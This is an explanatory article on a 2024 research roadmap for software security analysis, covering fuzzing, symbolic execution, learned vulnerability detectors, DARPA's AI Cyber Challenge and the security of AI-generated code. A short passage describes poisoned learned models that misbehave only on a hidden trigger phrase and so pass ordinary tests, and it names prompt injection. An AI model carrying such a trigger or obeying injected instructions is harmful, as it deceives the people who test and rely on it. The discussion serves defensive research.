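# "Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond": the research roadmap by Marcel Böhme and coauthors

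## What the roadmap is and the methods it starts from

Software security analysis is the part of computer science that deals with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its practitioners try to find these flaws before attackers do, and to limit the damage from those that nobody found. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (2024), by Marcel Böhme, Eric Bodden and four colleagues, is a research agenda for this field. It surveys the methods in use in 2024 and then lists 31 challenges and opportunities, numbered O1 to O31. The agenda is meant for the software of the coming years, some of it written by machines, some of it consisting of neural networks, and nearly all of it dependent on components maintained by third parties.

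### Origin and authors

The roadmap belongs to a special issue of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM), a leading journal in the field. According to the issue's editorial, *A 2030 Roadmap for Software Engineering* by Pezzè, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), the issue grew out of a workshop in Porto de Galinhas, Brazil, on 15 and 16 July 2024, where 62 participants discussed what generative AI and other recent changes meant for their discipline. Researchers had submitted 76 papers, and the organisers invited those who wrote 58 of them to attend and extend their work. (Pezzè, Ciniselli and colleagues give the number as 59 in their workshop report, *The Trailer of the ACM 2030 Roadmap for Software Engineering*.) After review, 33 papers went into the issue. Members of the journal's editorial board wrote four more to complete it, including the security roadmap. The other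 three cover AI in software engineering, the human side of software engineering, and automatic programming.

So the roadmap did not have to compete with the workshop submissions for a place in the issue. Böhme called it an invited "Perspective Paper" on the social network Bluesky. It was peer reviewed, but the reviewers came from the same editorial board, of which Böhme has been a member since 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025). The issue also includes an article on finding and repairing vulnerabilities with language models and two on supply chains.

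Böhme and colleagues posted the preprint in September 2024, two months after the workshop. The journal version was online before the end of that year, and the special issue followed in May 2025. The abstract changed only in wording between the two versions. Where the preprint calls for methods to "evaluate and maximize" the security of code that machines help to write, the journal version has "assess and maximize". In June 2026, Scanniello's university record of the article (2025) showed seven citations in the Scopus database and six in Web of Science, which is modest for a paper meant to guide a research community.

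The 212 entries in the reference list give a fair idea of each author's expertise. Böhme, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, works on statistical reasoning about programs and on fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of generated inputs. Bodden (Paderborn University and Fraunhofer IEM) builds static analyses, which trace data through code without running it. Cristian Cadar, of Imperial College London, co-created KLEE, a tool for symbolic execution, which solves for the inputs that lead down each path of a program. Tevfik Bultan, at Santa Barbara, has published on the analysis of text strings, access rules in cloud systems, and the leakage of secrets through side effects such as running time. Yang Liu, in Singapore, studies the networks of shared components from which programmers build software. Giuseppe Scanniello, in Salerno, has measured how many open-source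 projects publish a list of their components and has tried out security tools in teaching. The six do not state who wrote which part, but their fields closely match the paper's headings, and their own interests probably influenced the choice of topics.

### The methods, on one example

Böhme and colleagues judge that several analysis techniques matured in the decade before 2024 and that many software projects had begun to adopt them. A short function in the programming language C can show how the techniques differ.

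```c
int greet(const unsigned char *msg, int len) {
    char name[16];
    if (len < 5) return -1;
    if (msg[0] != 'N' || msg[1] != 'A' ||
        msg[2] != 'M' || msg[3] != 'E') return -1;
    int n = msg[4];               /* length stated by the sender, 0 to 255 */
    if (n > len - 5) return -1;   /* message shorter than stated */
    memcpy(name, msg + 5, n);     /* flaw: nothing checks that n <= 16 */
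    return show(name, n);
}
```

The function takes a message from the network, checks that it begins with the letters NAME, reads the next byte as the length of a name, and copies that many bytes into a 16-byte space in memory. A sender who states a length of 17 or more, and supplies the bytes, overwrites whatever is next to that space. A skilled attacker can use this to take control of the whole program. Adding one line before the copy fixes the bug: `if (n > 16) return -1;`.

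Formal verification needs the code and a specification, such as the statement that `greet` writes only inside `name`, whatever the message. A proof tool tries to derive the statement from the code. Here it fails at the copy, because nothing implies that `n` is at most 16. Once the programmer adds the missing line, the proof succeeds and covers every message. Researchers have built a small operating-system kernel, seL4, and a compiler, CompCert, with machine-checked proofs of this kind. Böhme and colleagues say such proofs take years of doctoral-level expertise and a specification that is often larger than the code. The finished systems tend to lack features or speed that their unverified rivals have, and later changes to the code can require extensive work on the proof. In *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, a later roadmap for the same journal, Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues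 (2025) want machines to do this work by synthesising both the program and its proof.

A static analyser also works from the code alone, but its user describes kinds of flaw rather than what the program is for. Suppose the user has marked network data as untrusted and the length given to `memcpy` as a dangerous place for it. The analyser follows `msg[4]` into `n` and `n` into the copy, and prints a warning. Many popular security tools do little more than this. To handle large programs, they skip most reasoning about arithmetic, so they may print the same warning after the repair, when it is a false positive (a report of a flaw that doesn't exist). Abstract interpretation, a more rigorous form of static analysis, would track the possible values of `n`, which range from 0 to 255 before the repair and from 0 to 16 after it, so it would no longer print the warning once the code was repaired.

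Böhme and colleagues name scale as the persistent difficulty. They add that most security analysers trade some soundness for fewer false alarms, which means they skip certain program behaviour and miss real flaws. An analyser also reports only what it has been configured to report, so there would be no warning if nobody had put `memcpy` on the list.

Fuzzing instead starts from the running program. A black-box fuzzer sends inputs and observes only the program's responses. Random bytes begin with NAME about once in 4.3 billion attempts (256 to the fourth power), so a black-box fuzzer for `greet` is nearly useless until someone gives it the message format. Black-box fuzzers with this kind of knowledge built in have found hundreds of critical bugs in mature compilers and database systems.

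Coverage-guided fuzzing, called greybox fuzzing in the roadmap, avoids much of this. The fuzzer records which branches of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new one, and makes small changes to the inputs it has kept. Because `greet` compares one letter at a time, a message that starts with N gets one comparison further than the rest, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. If messages are 100 bytes long and each attempt sets one random byte to a random value, finding the next correct letter takes 25,600 attempts on average. Finding all four takes roughly 100,000 attempts, which a computer can make in minutes.

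A greybox fuzzer produces a concrete message that makes the program fail, so no developer can dismiss the result as a false alarm. Böhme and colleagues report that by 2024 OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs several greybox fuzzers on open-source software, had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities and over 36,000 bugs in more than a thousand projects. Böhme has an interest here, since the service includes a technique from his group. The limits he and his colleagues see are practical. Someone who knows both the tool and the program has to write the code that connects them, and researchers usually expect a full fuzzing campaign to last 24 hours, while a developer who has just changed ten lines would like an answer in minutes.

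Symbolic execution replaces the guessing with algebra. The tool treats the bytes of the message as unknowns m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on, and collects the conditions under which execution arrives at the copy. To these it adds the condition for an overrun:

len ≥ 5, m₀ = 'N', m₁ = 'A', m₂ = 'M', m₃ = 'E', m₄ ≤ len − 5, m₄ > 16

A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such a list, returns values such as m₄ = 17 and len = 22, which give the tool an attack message on its first try. The technique dates from the 1970s but became practical only in the last couple of decades. Companies including Microsoft, Fujitsu and Samsung have adopted it. Its main limit is the number of paths. Leaving `show` aside, `greet` has seven paths, six that return early and one that reaches the copy. A server that handles ten such messages in a row has 7¹⁰ paths, or about 282 million. The conditions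 in real programs can also be too hard for the solver. In *Testing and Analysis in the AI Era*, a talk of May 2026, Cadar presented an executor of this type that uses language models and AI agents to extend the classical technique.

Machine-learning detectors from the years before 2024 instead train on functions that people have labelled as vulnerable or safe. Given the text of `greet`, such a detector predicts whether the function is vulnerable. Böhme and colleagues criticise these models because their accuracy dropped quickly on code from outside the training data, and because many of them flagged only a function or a whole file, which is little help to the person who has to repair it. Newer detectors pointed to a line and named a type of flaw, but in 2024 it was still unclear whether developers could act on that information.

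Runtime protection guards against flaws that the other methods missed. The usual example is the stack canary. When `greet` starts, the compiled program places a secret value in memory between `name` and the address to which the function will return. A copy long enough to overwrite the address also overwrites the secret value. The program detects the change and crashes before the function returns, so the attacker usually gains nothing. Such protections target specific classes of error, mostly memory errors, and make attacks harder but not impossible. For example, an attacker who learns the secret value can overwrite it with the same value.

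### The oracle problem

Every method that runs a program needs an oracle, which decides whether the program's behaviour on an input is correct. An oracle is easy to provide for the flaw in `greet`, because writing outside the space set aside for `name` is wrong in any program. Compilers can add a sanitizer, which checks each memory access and stops the program at the first invalid one. Without a sanitizer, a fuzzer could send a 17-byte name that damages one unused byte, and fail to detect the flaw.

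Now suppose the copy is safe but `show` displays another user's name. Nothing crashes, and general rules about memory don't cover this error. Only someone who knows what the function should do can recognize it, and that person would have to write down the intended behavior in a form a machine can check.

Static analysis and symbolic execution could in principle find many kinds of flaw, but researchers have applied them mainly to memory errors and to injection, where an attacker hides commands in a program's input. Part of the reason is the importance of these flaws, since most security-critical code is still written in C and C++, which do not prevent memory errors. Böhme and colleagues also point to oracles, the means of telling whether a flaw has been found, which are easy to come by for these two kinds.

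Two kinds of oracle partly solve this problem. A differential oracle compares two programs that should agree, such as two compilers given the same source code, or the old and new versions of `greet`. A metamorphic oracle changes an input in a way whose effect is predictable. For example, adding bytes after the end of the stated name should not change what `greet` displays. Differential oracles have worked extremely well on compilers, and metamorphic oracles on database systems. Both work only when a suitable comparison is available, and they miss some functional errors. Written specifications are an older solution, but few programmers who use mainstream languages have adopted them.

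### The 31 items

Before turning to individual problems, Böhme and colleagues describe the systems they foresee. They expect effort to shift from building software to maintaining and hardening it. Programs will interact at run time with others that their developers never saw, and will change faster as machines write and review more of the changes. One system will combine memory-safe and unsafe languages with learned components whose answers are only probable, and more of these systems will act on the physical world. The roadmap then groups the problems under nine headings, two of which have subdivisions.

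| Heading in the paper | Items |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and security: security for machine learning | O1 analysis of learned systems; O2 their types of vulnerability; O3 vulnerabilities in machine-generated code |
| Machine learning and security: machine learning for security | O4 secure design; O5 vulnerability detection; O6 tool configuration and assistance; O7 sound evaluation |
| Security of evolving software | O8 program analysis for fast-changing software |
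| Supply chain security: composition analysis (identifying third-party parts) | O9 copied snippets in generated code; O10 risk from flawed components; O11 tools for the whole life cycle |
| Supply chain security: ecosystem | O12 long-term studies of ecosystem health; O13 ecosystem-wide repair; O14 supply chains of emerging systems |
| Supply chain security: data quality | O15 records that track each vulnerability; O16 benchmarks for composition analysis |
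| Supply chain security: open-source governance | O17 regulation and component lists; O18 standards and working practices |
| Beyond memory safety | O19 emerging vulnerability types; O20 checking and cleaning of input; O21 exposure of sensitive data |
| Beyond monolithic, fully virtual systems | O22 distributed systems; O23 separation of data in the cloud; O24 cyber-physical systems such as cars and robots |
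| Resilient computing | O25 risk analysis at design level; O26 compartments around risky parts |
| Emergent behaviours and vulnerability composition | O27 unintended behaviour across software layers; O28 attacks that chain several flaws |
| Security education | O29 a mandatory course; O30 security tools in software engineering courses |
| Law and policy making | O31 law and policy making |

Of the roadmap's 31 items, 27 open with a question, typically "How can we", and several open with three or four in a row. Some items then propose a detailed approach, as O1 does for neural networks, while others only describe the difficulty. The items are numbered but not ranked. Ten cover supply chains and one covers the law, which may reflect the six authors' expertise more than the size of the problems.

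"Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond" is not a forecast in the strict sense. It uses "expect" and "anticipate" often but attaches no probabilities, and 2030 is the only future year it mentions. It doesn't set that year as a deadline for any item. Its closest thing to a measurable target is in O8, where fuzzing after a code change should take minutes instead of a day. The roadmap as a whole is therefore hard to prove wrong, but the factual premises of individual items are easier to disprove. For example, O3 rests on the observation that programming assistants tend to produce faulty and potentially insecure code, and O19 rests on the expectation that attackers will turn to other flaws as memory errors become scarce.

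## Machine learning as a tool for finding vulnerabilities

Items O4 to O7 of the roadmap concern machine learning for security analysis. In 2024 Böhme and colleagues had hopes for it but distrusted much of the published evidence. Detectors scored well on academic benchmarks, but nobody could rule out that they were exploiting accidental patterns in the test data. Language models that reason and plan looked more promising, although they also made up facts.

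In O4, Böhme and colleagues expected models that read drawings as well as text to change very soon how developers design software, and they imagined a developer and a model working out an architecture together. They worried about whether the model would arrive at the right design, whether that design would be secure, whether it matters if the model proposes something different each time, and whether a model could find flaws in an architecture at all. They suggested no method, probably in part because no general test separates a secure architecture from an insecure one (the oracle problem). The experiments and contests described below all deal with finished code, so they don't address O4.

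The aim of O5 is to analyse code in any language and at any scale, with a tolerable number of false positives and false negatives. Somebody must encode a programming language's rules before a static analyser can work on it, but a model trained on enough examples can do without those rules. In 2024 it was unclear whether enough well-labelled vulnerabilities existed to train on. Böhme and colleagues also wanted "neurosymbolic" methods, which combine a learned model with established techniques such as symbolic execution. That was a good guess, since the best systems of 2025 are hybrids of roughly this sort.

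### Setting up tools without an expert

Security tools are general, so someone has to adapt them to each program. A fuzzer needs a driver, which is the code that connects it to the program, and usually a description of the input format. A static analyser has to be integrated into the build process. In O6, Böhme and colleagues look forward to a time when a layperson can do all this. As a precedent, they cite ChatAFL, a fuzzer for network servers that Meng, Mirchev and colleagues presented in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (2024). Böhme is one of that paper's four authors.

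The function `greet` from the previous section only required a message to start with four particular letters. A server that uses RTSP, a protocol for controlling video streams, is much harder to fuzz. It accepts ten types of request, each with its own layout, and only in certain orders. For instance, a request to play a video only works after a setup request has opened a session. The rules are written in English in a 92-page document. Older fuzzers such as AFLNet, on which ChatAFL builds, start from recorded messages between a client and a server and change them at random. This often breaks the format and rarely produces types of request missing from the recordings.

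ChatAFL queries a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at three points. Before fuzzing begins, it requests the layout of every message type in the protocol. The prompt contains two examples in the desired notation, so the model returns templates with fixed keywords and a placeholder wherever a value can vary. ChatAFL repeats the query five times and keeps what appears in most answers, which removes the occasional invented message type. During fuzzing, it mostly changes the placeholder values, not the keywords, so that the server continues to accept the messages. It still makes some changes without regard to the templates to reach unusual cases.

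The templates also show which message types are missing from the recordings. ChatAFL has the model insert these, two at a time, at suitable places in a recorded conversation. Finally, ChatAFL queries the model when the fuzzer is stuck, meaning it has made 512 attempts in a row (roughly ten minutes) without new coverage. It sends the model the conversation so far and asks for a message that would move the server into a different state.

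To check the templates, two of the researchers spent eight hours extracting the RTSP layouts by hand, then compared them with 50 answers from the model. For nine of the ten message types, every template was identical to theirs. For the tenth, the play request, 15 of the 50 answers left out one optional field.

Meng and colleagues then ran ChatAFL and two older fuzzers, AFLNet and NSFuzz, on six widely used servers, ten times each for 24 hours. On average, ChatAFL covered 48% more transitions between states and 30% more states than AFLNet, but only 5.8% more branches of the code. The templates account for 3.0 percentage points of the gain in branches, the added messages for 0.8 and the queries at a standstill for 2.0. The gains in states look larger partly because the benchmark counts states by the response codes that the server sends back. ChatAFL also found nine previously unknown flaws,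 seven of them in a single streaming server. AFLNet found three of the nine and NSFuzz found four. One of the flaws can be triggered only with a pause request, which was not in the recordings and which neither older fuzzer generated.

The roadmap is generous in describing this work as translating hundreds of pages of specification into a format that a fuzzer can use, because ChatAFL gives the model the protocol's name but not the specification. ChatAFL therefore depends on the model having seen the specification in training, and Meng and colleagues concede that it may do poorly on proprietary protocols for this reason. They tested only text-based protocols.

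Later tools address some of these limits. *MultiFuzz* (2025) retrieves passages from the protocol documents themselves and reportedly achieves better coverage than ChatAFL on RTSP. *APFuzz* (2026) uses a language model to recognise the fields in binary messages. For *AFL-ICP* (2026), a coding agent wrote the message parsers, state handlers and response checks for four industrial protocols. *AFL-ICP* comes closest to the aim of O6, because an expert would otherwise have to write that code.

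### What a high score is worth

O7 is about evaluation. Some papers had reported false-positive rates below 6% and false-negative rates of 7%, far lower than industry was used to from other security tools. Böhme and colleagues doubted that these rates reflected a real ability to find vulnerabilities, and called for evaluation methods that rule out other explanations.

Even if the numbers were right, most of the detector's warnings would be false in a program with few flawed functions. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A detector that misses 7% of flaws and wrongly flags 6% of sound functions would find about 9 of the 10 and raise about 599 false alarms. The developer would have to read about 65 warnings for each real flaw found. On a test set in which half the functions are flawed, 94% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. Popular test sets are often close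 to that balance. In Devign, for example, nearly 46% of the functions are labeled "vulnerable".

The numbers were probably wrong too. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) examined six detectors, five of them from the leaderboard of a well-known benchmark. All six were small language models that other researchers had trained on code and that Risse and Böhme then trained further on labelled functions.

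In their first experiment, they rewrote the test functions without changing what the code does, for example by reordering parameters or adding a comment. Average accuracy on Devign fell by 2.5 percentage points. Training on functions rewritten in the same way recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Earlier researchers had taken this kind of recovery as a sign of greater robustness. But when the training functions were rewritten differently from the test functions, the loss grew to 3.2 points. The detectors had learned to ignore only the particular rewriting they were trained on.

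For the second experiment, Risse and Böhme collected 13,100 functions labelled as vulnerable from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, together with the repaired version of each. The six detectors had an average accuracy of 65.7% on the standard test but 43.4% on these pairs, where the best reached 52.7%. A detector that classifies both versions of a function the same way is right exactly half the time, so a detector scores below 50% only if it gets both versions wrong more often than it gets both right.

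The labels in this dataset are poor. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled as vulnerable and could confirm only 68. This lowers the best possible score, because a detector has no sound basis for telling the two functions in a pair apart if neither has a real flaw. But by a rough calculation, a perfect detector would still score about 85%, so bad labels can't explain the result.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) went on to question the task itself. They surveyed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the detector classifies a single function as vulnerable or not, without the rest of the program.

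`greet` shows why this may be impossible. Its flaw is that a sender can state a name length above 16. But suppose its only caller first rejects every message longer than 21 bytes. The letters NAME and the length take up five of those bytes, which leaves at most 16 for the name. `greet` already rejects messages too short to hold a name of the stated length, so the copy can never overrun and this program is not vulnerable, even though the text of `greet` is unchanged.

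To find out how common such cases are, two of the researchers spent over 150 hours on 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 contained a real vulnerability. For all 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function to decide, most often about the functions it calls or the arguments it receives. They also took 90 functions labelled as secure and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

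To explain how detectors got high scores on a task that lacks the necessary information, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no information about the order or structure of the code. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96 | 86 |
| Devign | 68 | 62 |
| DiverseVul | 48 | 11 |

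(F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of flaws found. A perfect detector scores 100.)

On the first two datasets, then, a program that cannot analyse code at all can get most of a top score. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the published detectors relied on similar shortcuts. On DiverseVul, the shortcut hardly worked. Böhme is an author of both studies and of the roadmap, so independent support is useful. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) provides some, having found that detectors with reported scores of up to 99% did much worse on entire codebases.

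### Proof by running the program

Risse and colleagues suggested several better tasks. One, which they called much stronger, was to have the machine produce a test case that demonstrates the flaw in the actual program. Automated systems now usually take this approach. The test case is called a proof of vulnerability, but it is an input to the program and is unrelated to the mathematical proofs of formal verification.

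To find the flaw in `greet`, a language model might first search the code, with help from a static analyser, for places where outside data reaches a risky operation, and list the copy in `greet` as a candidate. It would then read the functions that call `greet` to work out what form a message must have when it arrives there, and write a short script that generates a message with an overlong name. The system would compile the program with a sanitizer and run it on that message. If the sanitizer reported an overrun, the system could show the flaw to a developer. Otherwise, the model could examine the result and try again, or stop.

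Running the program supplies the oracle that the earlier detectors lacked, because the sanitizer, not the model, determines whether the program misbehaved. The run also accounts for context. If a caller rejects messages above 21 bytes, the attack message never reaches the copy and the candidate fails. In the example with 10,000 functions, a system could try to prove all of the roughly 608 warnings and show the developer only those it proved, at most 9. It would still miss flaws, since a failed attempt doesn't show that the code is safe. It also needs a sanitizer or some other check that detects the misbehaviour, and no such check would detect `show` displaying another user's name.

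The largest public test of this approach so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the code of all seven. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that the language models could not have memorised them in training.

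Five of the seven systems combined fuzzing with a language model that wrote proofs of vulnerability. An input from the model that fails to trigger a flaw may still reach new code, which makes it a good starting point for the fuzzer. Three of the systems also fed the fuzzer's discoveries back to the model. The winner, Atlantis, used nearly every available technique, including symbolic execution. The two systems in which no language model wrote proofs came sixth and seventh. One would expect this if such proofs help, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven teams, which differed in many other ways.

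Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws in the projects. A successful task, such as a proof or a repair, cost $152 on average. These are strong results for software working without human help, and the real flaws make them hard to dismiss as an artefact of the benchmark.

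However, the 54 flaws are the combined total for all seven systems, and some features of the contest made the task easier than ordinary practice. Thirty of the planted flaws were in recent code changes that the organisers pointed out, none longer than about 1,400 lines. Every scored project already had fuzz drivers, and the organisers left five projects without them out of the scoring, so the contest hardly tested the main problem in O6. The scoring also did little to discourage false alarms, since a team whose submissions on a project were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points there.

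### The model or its tools

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025), presented in April 2026 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, seems to contradict all this. It compares language models with 23 simple measurements of a function, such as the number of its loops, local variables or pointer operations. The test set, PrimeVul, has about 224,500 functions, of which 2.7% are vulnerable. A classifier that used only the measurements had an F1 score of 20.3, and the best language model had 20.7, which is not a significant difference. The number of local variables alone gave the classifier over 90% of its score.

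None of the models in this comparison dates from 2025 or 2026, though, and none could search the rest of the program or run anything. Five are specialised code models, with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, that the researchers trained further for the task. The other two are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which scored between 5 and 6, barely above the 4.4 of random guessing. Risse and colleagues had also shown that the task was unanswerable in most cases, so a model that scored 20 may be bad at finding vulnerabilities or may have had too little information. The paper is therefore good evidence against the older kind of detector and supports the doubts in O7, but it provides little evidence about the systems that took part in DARPA's contest.

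Konrad Rieck, one of its authors, argues more broadly that recent progress comes less from the language models than from the tools and environments around them, in *Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn't as advanced as we thought…* (2026), a press release from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. The experiment can't show this, since it gave the models no tools, but the contest offers some support. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most powerful reasoning models and gave cheaper ones small, well-defined tasks. The teams spent $359,000 in total, only $82,000 of it on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

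Fuzzers, sanitizers and static analysers existed for years before language models could use them. Contestants in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal of August 2024 and 86% in the final a year later. Models, tools and contest rules all changed in that year, and nobody has measured how much each contributed to the increase.

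## What can be guaranteed about learned, generated and ordinary software

Running a program can prove that it has a flaw, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none. In O1 to O3, Böhme and colleagues address this problem for neural networks and for code generated by language models. They ask for limited but checkable claims, such as an upper bound on how often a program fails. They do not promise that any software will be secure, and their abstract assumes that some flaws will escape every search.

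### Analysing a neural network

Most security analyses examine a program's instructions. But a neural network's instructions do little more than multiply and add numbers, and its behaviour depends almost entirely on the weights learned in training. O1 suggests a formal and an empirical way to make statements about such a system.

On the formal route, a tool turns the network into an ordinary program with exactly the same behaviour, which existing verifiers and static analysers can then process. Alternatively, the tool skips the program and extracts a mathematical model of all the network's possible runs. For a small network the translation is easy. One artificial neuron might compute

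y = max(0, 2a − b − 1)

which is a single line of C. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, y never exceeds 1, because the expression is largest at a = 1 and b = 0. This is a proof for all inputs, but the method gets harder with size. Each neuron of this type has two cases, one where the result is zero and one where it is positive, so a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but the difficulty is the same one that symbolic execution has with paths. The one reference that Böhme and colleagues give for translation is to a paper on parallel techniques for verifying neural networks, so translation was probably more a proposal than an established method.

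The tool also needs a property to prove. Nobody can define "shows a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, so no tool can prove that a network recognises every pedestrian. Robustness is easier to define, as the requirement that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. It is a "hyperproperty" because checking it means comparing several runs, and the roadmap proposes to test such properties by experiment.

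The empirical approach treats the network as a black box. The analyst samples inputs as often as they occur in ordinary use (the operational distribution), runs the network on them and calculates how much uncertainty remains. This works for any program the analyst can run.

### What 299 clean runs show

Suppose a program fails on an unknown share p of the inputs it receives in use. One random run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were greater than e, that probability would be less than (1 − e)ⁿ. The analyst therefore chooses n large enough that

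(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ d, which means n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e)

and, after n runs without a failure, can state with confidence 1 − d that the failure rate is at most e. For e = 1% and d = 5% the formula gives 298.07, so 299 clean runs are enough. A bound of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million.

This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The confidence applies to the procedure. An analyst who follows it will pass a program with a failure rate above 1% at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a particular program has a 95% chance of being within the 1% limit. The formula doesn't include the program's size, so 299 runs are enough for ten lines of code or a network with billions of weights.

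The conditions can be hard to meet. The runs have to be independent, future use has to resemble the sample, and a person or program has to recognise each failure. For the pedestrian detector, a person may have to look at all 299 pictures. Moreover, 299 runs are enough only if none of them fails. Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point in either direction requires 18,445 runs under the standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality.

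### Sampling from real use

Large software companies have many runs to analyse because people use their programs on millions of devices every day. Böhme (2022), in *Statistical Reasoning About Programs*, proposed analysing a small random sample of these runs, which adds almost no overhead for each user. One of his examples is GWP-ASan, a Google tool that places guards around a few randomly chosen blocks of memory and reports any program that touches the guards. In 18 months it found over 140 bugs in the Chrome browser and over 2,000 in other Google products.

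Böhme sees two advantages of sampling over formal tools. First, the sampled runs use the real machine, the real compiler and all third-party components, so the analysis doesn't depend on a model that may leave some of these out. Second, lowering the sampling rate widens the margin of error by a calculable amount, whereas nobody knows how much a static analyser misses when it gives up soundness for speed.

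Estimating the probability of a failure that has never occurred is harder. Dividing failures by runs gives zero, which is too optimistic. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2023) start from an old correction, Laplace smoothing. If c of n runs reached the failure, the estimate is (c + 2)/(n + 4), so 299 runs without a failure give an estimate of 2/303, or 0.66%.

They compared this formula with two tools that compute the probability from the code itself. Sampling produced an accurate estimate for all 32 small Java programs, while the tools did so for 15 and 17. The score of 32 is a little generous because one estimate took 4,904 seconds, which is over the 15-minute limit. Also, for the 12 programs whose true probability was zero or close to it, an estimate of one in a million counted as accurate.

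For larger programs, Lee and Böhme also use the program's structure. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, every run reaches one branch, only three reach another, and none takes the rare side of either. Simple smoothing gives the two rare sides the same probability. The structure-aware method multiplies the chance of reaching each branch by the chance of then taking its rare side, which gives about 0.2% for the first and 0.09% for the second. They tested the method on ten programs of up to 44,686 lines, using a tenth of the expected number of runs needed to reach the target. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 8 on average, compared with 19 for simple smoothing.

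### Inputs that an attacker chooses

One of the 32 Java programs illustrates the main objection to relying on sampling. It fails only if its input is exactly 1000. A random 32-bit integer equals 1000 about once in 4.3 billion runs, so a sampling method correctly estimates that the failure is extremely rare. But an attacker who reads the code can send 1000 and trigger the failure on the first attempt. Attackers don't draw their inputs from the operational distribution, so the failure rate under attack can't be inferred from a low failure rate in ordinary use. For example, the flawed function `greet` would pass a test of 299 messages from honest senders with short names.

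Böhme lists adversarial behaviour among the open challenges and notes that GWP-ASan is not meant to detect or prevent ongoing attacks. He also concedes that most real systems violate the assumption that runs are independent and drawn from an unchanging distribution. One partial answer is to sample runs from something that behaves more like an attacker, such as a fuzzer. The bound then shows that this fuzzer is unlikely to find a failure soon, but a cleverer attacker might still find one.

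Tests on a clean sample of inputs can miss a learned system's vulnerability to the attacks that Böhme and colleagues list in O2. In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for inputs that make the system give a wrong output, for example by altering malware until a learned detector no longer flags it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. A poisoned model may misbehave only when it receives a trigger phrase that no ordinary user types, so it can pass any number of ordinary tests.

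Data privacy attacks extract secrets from the system's answers. An attacker may find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference), reconstruct some of that data (model inversion) or copy the model itself (model extraction). A test that checks one answer at a time can miss these attacks, because every answer may be correct. O2 doesn't mention prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in a text it is processing. Böhme and coauthors do expect further types of attack and ask how to detect and mitigate them, but O2 proposes no method.

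### How often generated code is insecure

O3 is about code that a model writes. In 2024 Böhme and colleagues feared that busy programmers would accept complicated generated code without much thought, and that this would bring vulnerabilities into products faster. They also asked whether generated code could become more secure than code written by people.

Recent measurements support the fear. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) presents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions never mention security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure. Six leading coding agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. For every agent, about two-thirds or more of the working solutions were insecure. Asking for security may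 not be enough to fix this. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, most working solutions were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, with no improvement over time. The best of the 11 newest models, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Veracode sells security testing, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but the results from the academic benchmark are worse.

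These rates are probably too high for everyday code, because the tasks focus on places where mistakes are likely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public repositories, 12.1% of which contained a detectable weakness. That figure is probably too low, since many files contain little that needs securing and every detection method misses some weaknesses.

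These results don't show that machines write less secure code than people do, because the benchmark's 150 vulnerabilities come from real software and so include only cases in which the original code had already failed. An older comparison, described in *Beyond Passing Tests*, has the same bias. Asare and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot scenarios in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, though less consistently than a human would. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that user studies of programmers with AI assistants reached partly conflicting conclusions. In one, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure.

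### What disagreement between programs proves

Someone who generates a program with a language model usually has no correct version to compare it with. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), Valentin, Madadi and two colleagues, including Böhme, instead compare several versions of the program written by the same model.

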